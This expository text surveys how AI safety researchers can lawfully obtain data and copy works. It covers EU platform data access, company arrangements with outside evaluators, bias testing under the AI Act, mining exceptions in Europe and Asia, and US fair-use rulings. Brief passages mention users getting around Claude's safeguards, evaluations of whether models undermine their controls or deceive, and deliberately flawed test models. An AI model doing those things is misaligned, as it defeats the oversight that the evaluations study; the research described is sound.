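Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, gives researchers a way to get data without relying on volunteers or a company's goodwill. It applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers research on systemic risks in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children.

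Researchers who need only public posts apply to the platform. For non-public data, such as records of what a platform recommended to users, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán handles most of this work because most of the large platforms have their European base there. The regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. It can then require the platform to provide the data, though the platform may ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security.

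This route could support studies that can't be done with public collections of data. A team could find out whether a platform's recommendations led teenagers from diet videos to posts about self-harm, which requires knowing what the platform showed each user and in what order. The team would have to say in advance which data it needed, so the route suits a precise hypothesis better than open-ended exploration. Another approved team could request the same data and test the result, but a member of the public could not.

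Few people have so far used the data access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. Researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot concluded in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained. For public data, the Weizenbaum Institute found inconsistent application forms, poor data and platforms that stalled requests. The system for non-public data opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data that day. Its application was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team had not proved, among other things, its status as vetted researchers, its independence from commercial interests or its ability to keep the data secure. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, which suggests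 that newcomers will find it even harder.

On 19 May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first data access requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). By then 49 researchers had used the mechanism, and AI risks were among their main subjects (MLex, *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting*, 2026).

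Until this year, the rule was of little use for studying chatbots themselves. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the three services must comply by January 2027. From then on, a vetted researcher should be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, such as inaccurate answers from ChatGPT about voting.

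It is unclear how much private conversation data such a request could obtain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI over the coming months. A regulator might accept a request for statistics on how often ChatGPT cites unreliable sources but refuse one for a hundred thousand chats about depression. The rule does not cover chatbots with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, however risky they are.

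The privacy objection is harder to answer here than for WildChat, because nobody asks the users for permission. The law relies on vetting and security to protect them, and researchers must also comply with the GDPR. Researchers who find the process too slow might prefer to scrape public posts, but platforms' terms of service often forbid that.

### Access by agreement with a company

Anthropic tried a compromise in the spring of 2026, letting three outside groups design their own studies and run them through Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the results, based on roughly 250,000 conversations for each group. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that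 affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

The outside researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each chat, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every resulting group before handing over the descriptions and counts. The researchers never saw the conversations. Under the terms in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and information that might help people misuse Claude, but it had no say over the findings. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. A researcher studying those methods would lose the most useful part of the data.

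Specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect people better but make rare behaviour even harder to study.

Accuracy was the bigger problem. A badly worded question can sort chats into misleading categories, and nobody can open the chats to find the mistake. The outside teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's different traffic. Anthropic had to remove one question from Oxford's results. The company also warns that if a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and has no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every chat.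 A safety researcher who missed this could report a high rate of harm that was only a result of the wording.

In late 2026, companies also began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which publishes its own results. The first major report under this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. Months earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

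OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

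These evaluators can answer questions about training and internal use that no one could answer from a dataset. But their announced work concerns how models behave rather than what users write, and a contract to study one does not automatically give access to the other. Academics have no right to apply, because the company chooses its evaluators. Another team that doubted METR's conclusions would need its own agreement to examine the redacted evidence.

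### Bias testing and sensitive data

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives Muslim patients worse medical advice has to know which patients are Muslim, but chats rarely include that information. Testers can partly work around this by sending the same question under names that suggest different backgrounds and comparing the answers. Real conversations help them choose realistic questions. A 2024 OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues analysed 10,000 conversations to identify 66 common uses of ChatGPT, then looked for bias across them.

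Changing the name shows whether the model reacts to a name, but not whether real patients from one group get worse help, which may depend on how they describe their symptoms or which illnesses they ask about. Researchers can try to guess users' backgrounds, as OpenAI did in its usage study when it inferred gender from first names, but some guesses will be wrong. Guessing can also create a legal problem, because an inference about someone's religion can be special-category data under the GDPR, though gender is not.

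The original version of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, let providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use sensitive "special-category" data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amendment in force since late July 2026 extends this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, so the developer of a general chatbot can now use it. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends.

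The developer must not let other parties access the data either. This protects the patients but prevents an outside auditor from repeating the test on the same records. A university studying another organisation's chatbot is usually neither a provider nor a deployer, so the new permission does not cover it, and it has to rely on explicit consent or a national research law. It could ask volunteers to donate their chats and state their religion or ethnicity, much as *How People Use ChatGPT* links donated histories to age, gender and country. The sample would be small and limited to people willing to share such information, but other researchers could apply to check the result.

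## When may researchers mine protected works without permission in Europe and Asia?

Article 3 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and heritage institutions mine protected works, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works unless the owner has opted out. Member states had to write both articles into national law, so a researcher in Munich relies on German legislation, which is more generous than the directive in places.

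Both articles define mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. The earlier example, a university team's search for features inside a language model, fits this fairly well. A program analyses the text, and the output is a set of correlations between kinds of passage and patterns inside the model. The definition does not require the information to be about the text, though someone could object that the team is analysing the model and only uses the text to make it react. No court seems to have ruled on this.

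### Article 3 and research organisations

Article 2 of the directive defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Recital 12 gives hospitals that carry out research as an example, and lists public funding as one sign of a public-interest mission.

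A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and could get preferential access to its results. This matters in AI safety because outside evaluators often work closely with the companies whose models they test. Recital 12 concerns control through a company's structural position, for example as a shareholder or member. An evaluator that shows a developer its report a week before publication probably keeps its status, since being a client does not give the developer control. An institute probably loses its status if an AI company appoints its board and sees the results first.

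Article 3 covers only works to which the organisation has lawful access. Under Recital 14, that includes subscriptions, open-access publications and anything freely available online. The university team can therefore copy the e-books its library licenses and the web pages anyone can read. It has no lawful access to a pirate library, even if it wants to study a model trained on pirated books.

The team may keep its copies for scientific research, including to verify results, provided it stores them securely. Article 3 sets no fixed time limit for keeping them. Recital 15 lets member states appoint trusted bodies to store the copies, which would help if someone questioned the findings five years later, after the researchers had moved to other jobs.

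Under Recital 11, research organisations keep the exception when they work with companies, and may rely on a private partner to do the mining with its own tools. An AI company could therefore run the university's passages through its model on its own servers, which is useful because few universities can afford to run the largest models. The exception still belongs to the university, so the company would need another legal ground to keep the passages and train its next model on them.

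Article 3(1) of the European Union's directive relaxes rights in text, images, databases and press publications, but not in computer programs. This gap affects safety research in particular. A university team that wants to know where a model learned to write insecure code has to copy a lot of software, and for that it must rely on Article 4 or the code's own licence.

### Article 4 and the opt-out

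Article 4 does not restrict who may mine works or why. For example, a bank or a company's safety team may use it to analyse news reports. The works must be lawfully accessible, and the owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine them. Under Recital 18, reservations for material on the public web must be machine-readable, which can include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. For other material, a contract or a public declaration may be enough.

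Miners may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. A company that wants to keep them after finishing its analysis would have to argue that a later check of the results is itself mining. This argument is reasonable if the check means running the program again, but weaker if the company simply wants an archive.

The table sets out these differences and then places four kinds of researcher under each article.

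| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Computer programs | Not covered | Covered |
| Owner's opt-out | Has no effect | Ends the permission |
| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including verification, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Can be enforceable |
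| University | Yes | Yes, and needs it for software |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Probably, if research is its primary goal and no company controls it | Yes |
| Company's safety team | Only when it helps a research organisation with that organisation's project | Yes |
| Unaffiliated researcher | Not under the directive, though some national laws include individuals | Yes |

Nonprofit evaluators are the hardest to classify. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be scientific research, but an organisation that mainly runs routine checks for paying clients might struggle to show that research is its primary goal. The directive gives little guidance, because Recital 12 adds only that scientific research includes the natural and human sciences.

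Article 3 offers little to unaffiliated researchers, however good their work is, because the definition of a research organisation refers to an entity. Section 60d of Germany's Copyright Act extends the research exception to individuals who pursue non-commercial purposes. Elsewhere in the EU, a retired engineer who studies chatbots at home may be able to rely only on Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out.

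Opt-outs also limit what a company can study. A company's safety team needs copies of newspaper articles to test whether its model repeats them, but the newspapers most worried about copying are the most likely to have opted out. A university could make the same comparison under Article 3, while the company would need a licence or a university partner that ran the study as its own.

### Why a team cannot simply post its corpus

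Both articles relax the owner's control over copying and over extraction, which means taking material out of a protected database. They do not relax the owner's separate right to make works available to the public, so the university team cannot put its million passages online for other researchers to download.

This seriously limits interpretability research. If the team claims that a feature responds to threats, a sceptic will want to read the passages to see whether it also responds to crime novels.

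Recital 15 leaves peer review and joint research to the older, optional research exception in the 2001 directive, so countries have different rules on sharing. Germany's Section 60d lets a team give a limited group access for joint research, and lets individual outsiders see the copies to check the quality of the work. Access must end when the joint research or the check is finished. A Munich team could open its corpus to a journal's reviewer for a month, but could not post it on a public website. In October 2026, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind widely used open licences, asked the European Commission to add a right to make mined research datasets public (*Key Issues*, 2026).

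Without such a right, the team can publish its code, its feature labels and a list of the web addresses it used. Another university can then rebuild the web half of the corpus under Article 3, although some pages will have changed or disappeared, and the e-book half if its library has the same subscriptions. An unaffiliated reader probably cannot do the same. The team could also publish its recordings of the model's internal activity, but if someone could reconstruct the passages from them, that might amount to publishing the text.

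The 2001 directive lets member states permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, if the source is named and the use stays within fair practice. That could cover ten passages in the paper that show what a feature responds to, but a hundred thousand passages in an online appendix would be hard to describe as quotations.

The articles also give researchers no right to obtain material, so a university cannot use Article 3 to demand an AI company's training data.

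### Does mining include training a model?

Safety researchers train models as well as analyse them. They may retrain a model to see whether a fix removes an unwanted behaviour, or build one with a deliberate flaw to test whether their tools can detect it. Articles 3 and 4 can permit the copying this requires only if training counts as mining. A Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether it does under Article 4.

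In *Like Company v Google*, a company that runs Hungarian news sites complains about answers in which Google's chatbot Gemini summarizes its articles, and alleges that Google trained its models on them. One of the articles reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini summarized this article on request and added the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

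An Advocate General advises the Court by proposing an answer before the judges rule. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar proposed that the Court declare the questions about training inadmissible because they were hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The company also relied only on the press publishers' right, which covers the online use of news publications, and Szpunar does not consider training an online use.

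Szpunar discussed training anyway. He found that it involves copying protected works, so a developer in the EU needs permission or an exception. He concluded from the mining exception's wording, context and purpose that it generally covers the training of large language models. He then applied the three-step test, which limits every EU copyright exception. Under that test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. He thought such training passed each step.

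The same definition of mining applies to Article 3, so his reading should also help a university that trains a model for research. He was writing about Article 4, though, and warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar attached two conditions to training under Article 4. The developer must have lawful access, which rules out using obvious pirate sites or getting around technical protections, and must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts two kinds of entry as opt-outs: those in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid, and Google-Extended, an entry in that file that bars Google from using the site's content for Gemini. A reservation in a site's terms of use might also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

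It is unclear whether a newspaper that refuses "AI training" has also refused an interpretability study that trains nothing. The directive also does not specify what should happen to a corpus if an owner opts out after the material has been copied. Creative Commons complains that no agreed opt-out standard exists and that developers do not respect the existing tools, including robots.txt. A cautious company would treat any refusal of AI use as covering its safety work, and so would lose material that the owner may not have meant to withhold.

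#### Arguments for and against his reading

The directive's wording strongly supports Szpunar's conclusion. Training a language model is an automated process that analyses text and records statistical patterns in it. Text+'s *Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope* argues that EU lawmakers deliberately kept the definition broad to cover later techniques, even if few lawmakers had language models in mind in 2019. It also cites Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

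Opponents answer that lawmakers meant mining to produce information about works, whereas generative training produces a machine that can replace those works. According to *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, applying the exception to generative uses is incompatible with the three-step test. The opponents' argument has some force because, as the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar himself accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also thinks that negotiating licences one by one would be costly, and that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found that 18 cite no source, though he adds that this does not make them wrong.

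Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* warns authors against expecting too much from the three-step test. If training failed the test, developers would lose the exception but could train on open-access material instead, and authors would not automatically be better off.

Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training itself does not reproduce works, because the model encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing the protected expression. Even if training involved temporary copies, he thinks Article 4 would allow them where no valid opt-out exists. The first argument is less convincing for models that have memorised their training text. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the mining exception did not cover song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement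 of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports.

The Munich ruling could apply to a safety experiment. To test a method for detecting memorisation, a researcher might train a model on real song lyrics until it can recite them, which deliberately creates the kind of copy that the court put outside the exception. Using texts whose copyright has expired would avoid the problem.

The argument about replacing authors matters much less for most safety work. An interpretability study produces labels for a model's internal features, which don't compete with novels. If the Court of Justice eventually excluded generative training from the mining exception because of its effect on the market for books and news, a study that only analyses an existing model should still qualify.

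The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, they were still deliberating in late November and had set no date for a judgment. If they accept that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not rule on training at all. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the Court to be cautious with this case. In *Kneschke v LAION*, German courts have applied the mining exceptions to a dataset for AI training, but other national courts can disagree until the Court of Justice settles the matter.

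### The same study in Britain

The UK introduced its exception, section 29A, in 2014, relying on the optional research exception in the EU's 2001 directive (The IPKat, *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI*, 2025). Parliament never adopted the EU's 2019 directive, so the UK has no equivalent of that directive's Article 4.

Section 29A covers anyone doing research for a non-commercial purpose, so the retired engineer who falls outside Article 3 would qualify in Britain. A company's safety team almost certainly would not, however useful its findings, and would need licences or openly licensed text. Nonprofit evaluators are again harder to classify, because a test that a charity funds and publishes looks non-commercial, but the same test may not if it is done for a developer about to launch a product.

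A university team in Britain could collect its e-books and web pages, run them through the model and keep the copies for the same research, and copyright owners could not opt out. The wording fits slightly less well than the EU's, because section 29A permits computational analysis "of anything recorded in the work" and the team is partly analysing how a model responds. The team could argue that it is also analysing the works, since a model feature for legal disclaimers shows which passages contain them.

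The rules on sharing are stricter than in Germany, because section 29A bans passing copies to others and makes no exception for peer reviewers. A reviewer who wanted to see the passages could perhaps visit and use the team's computers. Otherwise she would have to assemble her own copies.

### The same study in Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits uses that are not for enjoyment of a work, to the extent necessary for their purpose. It is not limited to particular organisations, so universities, evaluators, companies and individuals can all rely on it. The article gives data analysis as an example and defines it to include extracting, comparing and classifying the elements of a large number of works. It does not require lawful access or mention opt-outs.

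Article 30-4 clearly covers the automated part of the interpretability study. The researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, some of which may come from novels. Article 30-4 probably covers this stage too, because their purpose is still to find out what the feature responds to, although they may incidentally enjoy some of the passages.

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits use "in any way", which is wider than a right to copy. A Japanese team could plausibly send its corpus to another laboratory that wanted to rerun the analysis. Posting whole novels for anyone to download would be much riskier, because many people would read them.

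Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs says in its guidance that copying a database its owner sells for data analysis, for example, would unreasonably prejudice the owner and so fall outside Article 30-4. If a publisher sells a collection of articles for mining, the team should buy it. The agency also warns that the article does not cover training in which the developer intends the model to reproduce the creative expression of the works. A memorisation experiment looks similar to an outside observer, so the team would have to show that it wanted the model to reproduce text only to measure memorisation.

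### The same study in Singapore

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits anyone to copy works for computational data analysis, for commercial or non-commercial purposes. The Act's definition covers using a program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work, and using a work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of information. For the second use, the Act gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. Generative models go beyond this example, but they fit the wording about improving a program. The law is therefore much clearer in Singapore than in the EU for a safety team that retrains a model on real text to correct a fault.

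The user must have lawful access to the material. Under the Act, someone who gets around a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use does not have lawful access, although any contract term that excludes the exception itself is void. The source must also normally be a legitimate copy. A researcher who did not know that her copy was infringing is still protected, unless it came from a flagrantly infringing website that she should have recognised as one.

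Singapore also lets the team supply its copies to another person to verify the analysis, or for collaborative research related to its purpose. The team may not use them for anything else. The interpretability team could give its million passages to a sceptical laboratory, which neither Article 3 nor section 29A would allow. It still could not release the corpus to the public. To reproduce passages in its published paper, it would rely on other exceptions, including Singapore's version of fair use.

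Copyright is territorial, so a project with partners in several countries needs a rule that permits the copies it makes in each. If the Singapore team sends its corpus to Munich for checking, section 244 allows the transfer, but the Munich laboratory makes a new copy when it saves the files. To rely on the German version of Article 3, the laboratory needs its own lawful access to the e-books, which the Singapore library's subscription may not provide.

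## When is copying for research fair use in the United States?

American copyright law has no general mining exception like the EU's Article 3 or Britain's section 29A. If the interpretability team worked at a university in Ohio, it would have to rely on fair use to copy its million passages. Fair use is a defence, so if a publisher sued and proved copying, the university would have to show that the copying was fair.

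Section 107 tells courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount and substantiality of the part used, compared with the whole work
- the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value

Judges weigh the factors together, so a user can lose on one or two and still win the case.

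### Search engines and photocopies

In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), authors sued a group of university libraries that had pooled digital scans of more than ten million works. Anyone could search the collection for a word, and the service returned page numbers and the number of matches, but no text. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, called this a "quintessentially transformative use", meaning that the copies served a different purpose from the originals. The court also allowed the libraries to copy whole books, because search required the full text, and to keep four copies of the collection, because they needed backups.

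A year later the same court ruled for Google in *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google had scanned more than 20 million books and showed searchers "snippets" of about an eighth of a page. It blocked parts of every book from appearing, and after weeks of searching, researchers working for the plaintiffs could recover no more than 16% of a book. Google also let people chart how often a word appeared in print over the centuries. The court did not think Google's profit motive outweighed the new purpose of the copies.

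*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) shows that copying for research at a company can fall outside fair use. The parties picked one of the oil company's several hundred scientists at random as a test case. He had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to keep in his files for later. His work was plainly research, which section 107 mentions, but the Second Circuit still ruled that the copying was not fair. The copies took the place of extra subscriptions, and Texaco could have bought a licence from a clearing house that collects fees for publishers.

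The appeals judges thought the trial judge had given too much weight to Texaco being a business, since it profited only indirectly from the copying. They still counted its commercial status against it, but relied more on its system of circulating journals for its scientists to copy. The trial judge, Pierre Leval, later wrote the Google opinion, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

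AI companies do both kinds of copying. A safety team that puts 200 papers on deception in a shared folder for everyone to read is in much the same position as Texaco's scientist. Running 200,000 papers through a program that removes dangerous biology from a model's training data is closer to HathiTrust, because nobody gets a free article to read.

### A feature study under each factor

The Ohio team's purpose is to explain a model, whereas people buy novels to read them. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court made this factor stricter. Judges now consider how different the new purpose is and weigh that against any commercial motive. The team is in a good position on both counts. Its main weakness is that researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Excerpts of a few lines resemble Google's snippets, but whole chapters would look more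 like Texaco's files.

The nature of the works counts somewhat against the team, because copyright protects novels more strongly than news reports or manuals. Copying users' chats with an AI assistant may count against it more, since people can own copyright in what they type and courts protect unpublished work more closely. This factor rarely decides a case, though, and HathiTrust and Google both won even though their collections included many novels.

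The team takes only passages from each book, while the two library cases allowed copying entire books where the purpose required it. If colleagues need the passages to check the results, the team can reasonably keep them. It would have trouble justifying keeping the complete e-books on its server if the study used only a page from each.

The effect on the market also favours the team, because a list of features does not replace a novel, but lost licence fees complicate this. The judges in *Texaco* counted them because a working market for photocopying licences existed, while the judges in *HathiTrust* refused to count them for a use that did not substitute for the books. A journal publisher that sells licences for computational analysis would cite *Texaco*, and the team would answer with *HathiTrust*. The team has the better argument as long as it does not post the passages online, where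 other people could read or mine them without paying.

### Two rulings on training with books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases against companies that had trained language models on books. Both companies won on the question of training, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered training, scanning and a library of pirated books separately. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) reproduces his summary. He found that training Claude on the books was fair and "exceedingly transformative". Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy and the company did not pass the scans on. He did not accept fair use as a defense for the pirated library. The Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* records that Anthropic downloaded at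 least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, knowing they were pirated. It kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them.

Copying books to train a model for a study can therefore be fair use at one stage and not at another. The ruling on scanning helps a company's safety team that wants to test its model against in-copyright books, because the team can buy and scan them. It is less helpful to a team that wants to send the scans to an outside evaluator, because Alsup relied on the fact that Anthropic had not shared its scans.

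In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria (2025) also called the training highly transformative and held that the nature of the books favoured the authors. Market harm decided the case. The authors argued that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but tests for the case never got the models to produce more than about 50 words from any book. They also claimed to have lost fees for training licences, but the judge refused to count this as market harm.

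Chhabria thought the plaintiffs had neglected a stronger argument, market dilution, in which a model trained on books produces so many competing books that fewer people buy the originals. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered almost no evidence of this, and he warned that other authors might do so. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) sums up the ruling well in its title. Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works.

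The disagreement matters much more to companies that sell chatbots than to safety researchers. A university that trains a small model to test whether a fix removes an unwanted behavior, and then shuts the model down, adds nothing to the market. A published model that writes fluent fiction could affect the market, even if its developers meant it only for research.

### What the ROSS appeal decided

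The first appeals court ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the company that had done the copying. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, places short summaries of points of law, called headnotes, above court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters' editors write the headnotes.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions and did not generate text of its own. To train it, ROSS hired a company that produced about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge compared 2,830 of the headnotes with the questions and the opinions, and held that no reasonable juror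 could doubt that the memo writers had copied 2,243 of them.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court based in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. Writing for the panel, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes how the trial judge had divided the fair use factors between the two sides, and Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) explains how the panel divided them.

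| Factor | Trial judge favoured | Appeals court favoured | Appeals court's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters | Both services help people find relevant law |
| Nature of the work | ROSS | ROSS, slightly | The headnotes were published and largely factual |
| Amount | ROSS | Thomson Reuters | ROSS took more than it needed, and each headnote is a complete work |
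| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters | ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw |

ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. The judges conceded that this "arguably" made a slight difference, but they compared the finished products and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". They distinguished Google's book search because it served a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them, whereas ROSS advertised itself against Westlaw and hoped to replace it. ROSS could also have written its questions from the free judicial opinions, but it used headnotes because they were quicker. The court responded that "ease is not a justification for copying".

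This reasoning helps most interpretability research, because its finished product is a set of labels, which does not substitute for a novel. But it weakens the fair use defence of anyone who builds a safety tool from a rival's work. Suppose one company sells a collection of forum posts that its staff have labelled for harassment, with a written explanation of each label. A start-up that copied the explanations to train a competing filter would be in much the same position as ROSS, even if the filter only displayed a score.

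The remark about ease could affect well-meaning researchers too. A feature study can often use books whose copyright has expired, or openly licensed web pages, so a publisher would ask why the team chose recent novels. Already having the novels on the server is not a good enough reason. The team might explain that it is studying how a model responds to modern speech, or how it handles the books it trained on.

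### The critics' answer

Matthew Sag, a law professor, criticised the trial ruling within hours of its release. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, he complained that the judge had ignored the closest precedents, including the two library cases and one that protected a plagiarism detector. In each, a computer processed protected text without showing it to readers as a substitute. Sag thought the judge had confused purpose with market harm, and that ROSS really differed from the earlier cases because it competed directly with the company whose work it copied. On this view, the ruling is only about competitors and might even help developers of generative AI, who mostly do not compete with one particular publisher.

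The appeals court did address Google's book search, so part of this criticism no longer applies. But Sag's main point still holds, because the panel counted ROSS's competition with Westlaw under both purpose and market effect. If courts treat competition as a reason to find that a use has no new purpose, a researcher whose employer sells a rival product starts at a disadvantage on both factors.

Sag also doubted that "necessity" was a very useful test, because almost any copying becomes necessary if one describes the goal narrowly enough. A researcher could use works whose copyright has expired if she said she needed "English text", but not if she said she needed "the text this model trained on".

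Library groups had asked the appeals court to rule the other way. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* quotes a brief that called any copyright in the headnotes "extraordinarily thin", and another from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want wide access to their work. The second brief warned that the trial judge's reasoning could inhibit many activities that fair use has long protected. After the ruling, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the panel had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to words that are practically the only way to express an idea. The doctrine is relevant because there are few ways to summarise a rule of law accurately in a sentence.

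Rightsholders drew the opposite lesson. The Copyright Alliance thinks the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants, even though ROSS's tool did not generate text (Madigan, 2026). According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

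The Third Circuit has been more favourable to another commercial research tool. In April 2026 it agreed that an online research platform would probably win a fair use defence for copying copyrighted building codes, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear its case, arguing that "the panel asked the wrong question" at every step (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The request appears to be pending. Unless the court changes it, the ROSS decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

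### The Copyright Office and the New York Times case

In May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. The Office thought that copying for non-commercial research or analysis was likely to be fair if it does not enable a model to reproduce parts of the works in its output. It thought that copying expressive works from pirate sources to produce competing content was unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. It placed many uses somewhere between these two.

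A university's feature study falls at the safer end of the fair use spectrum. So does training a classifier to spot threats, because the classifier outputs a label and no text. The Copyright Office's opinion does not bind judges, but a university's lawyers can cite it as the considered view of the agency that administers copyright.

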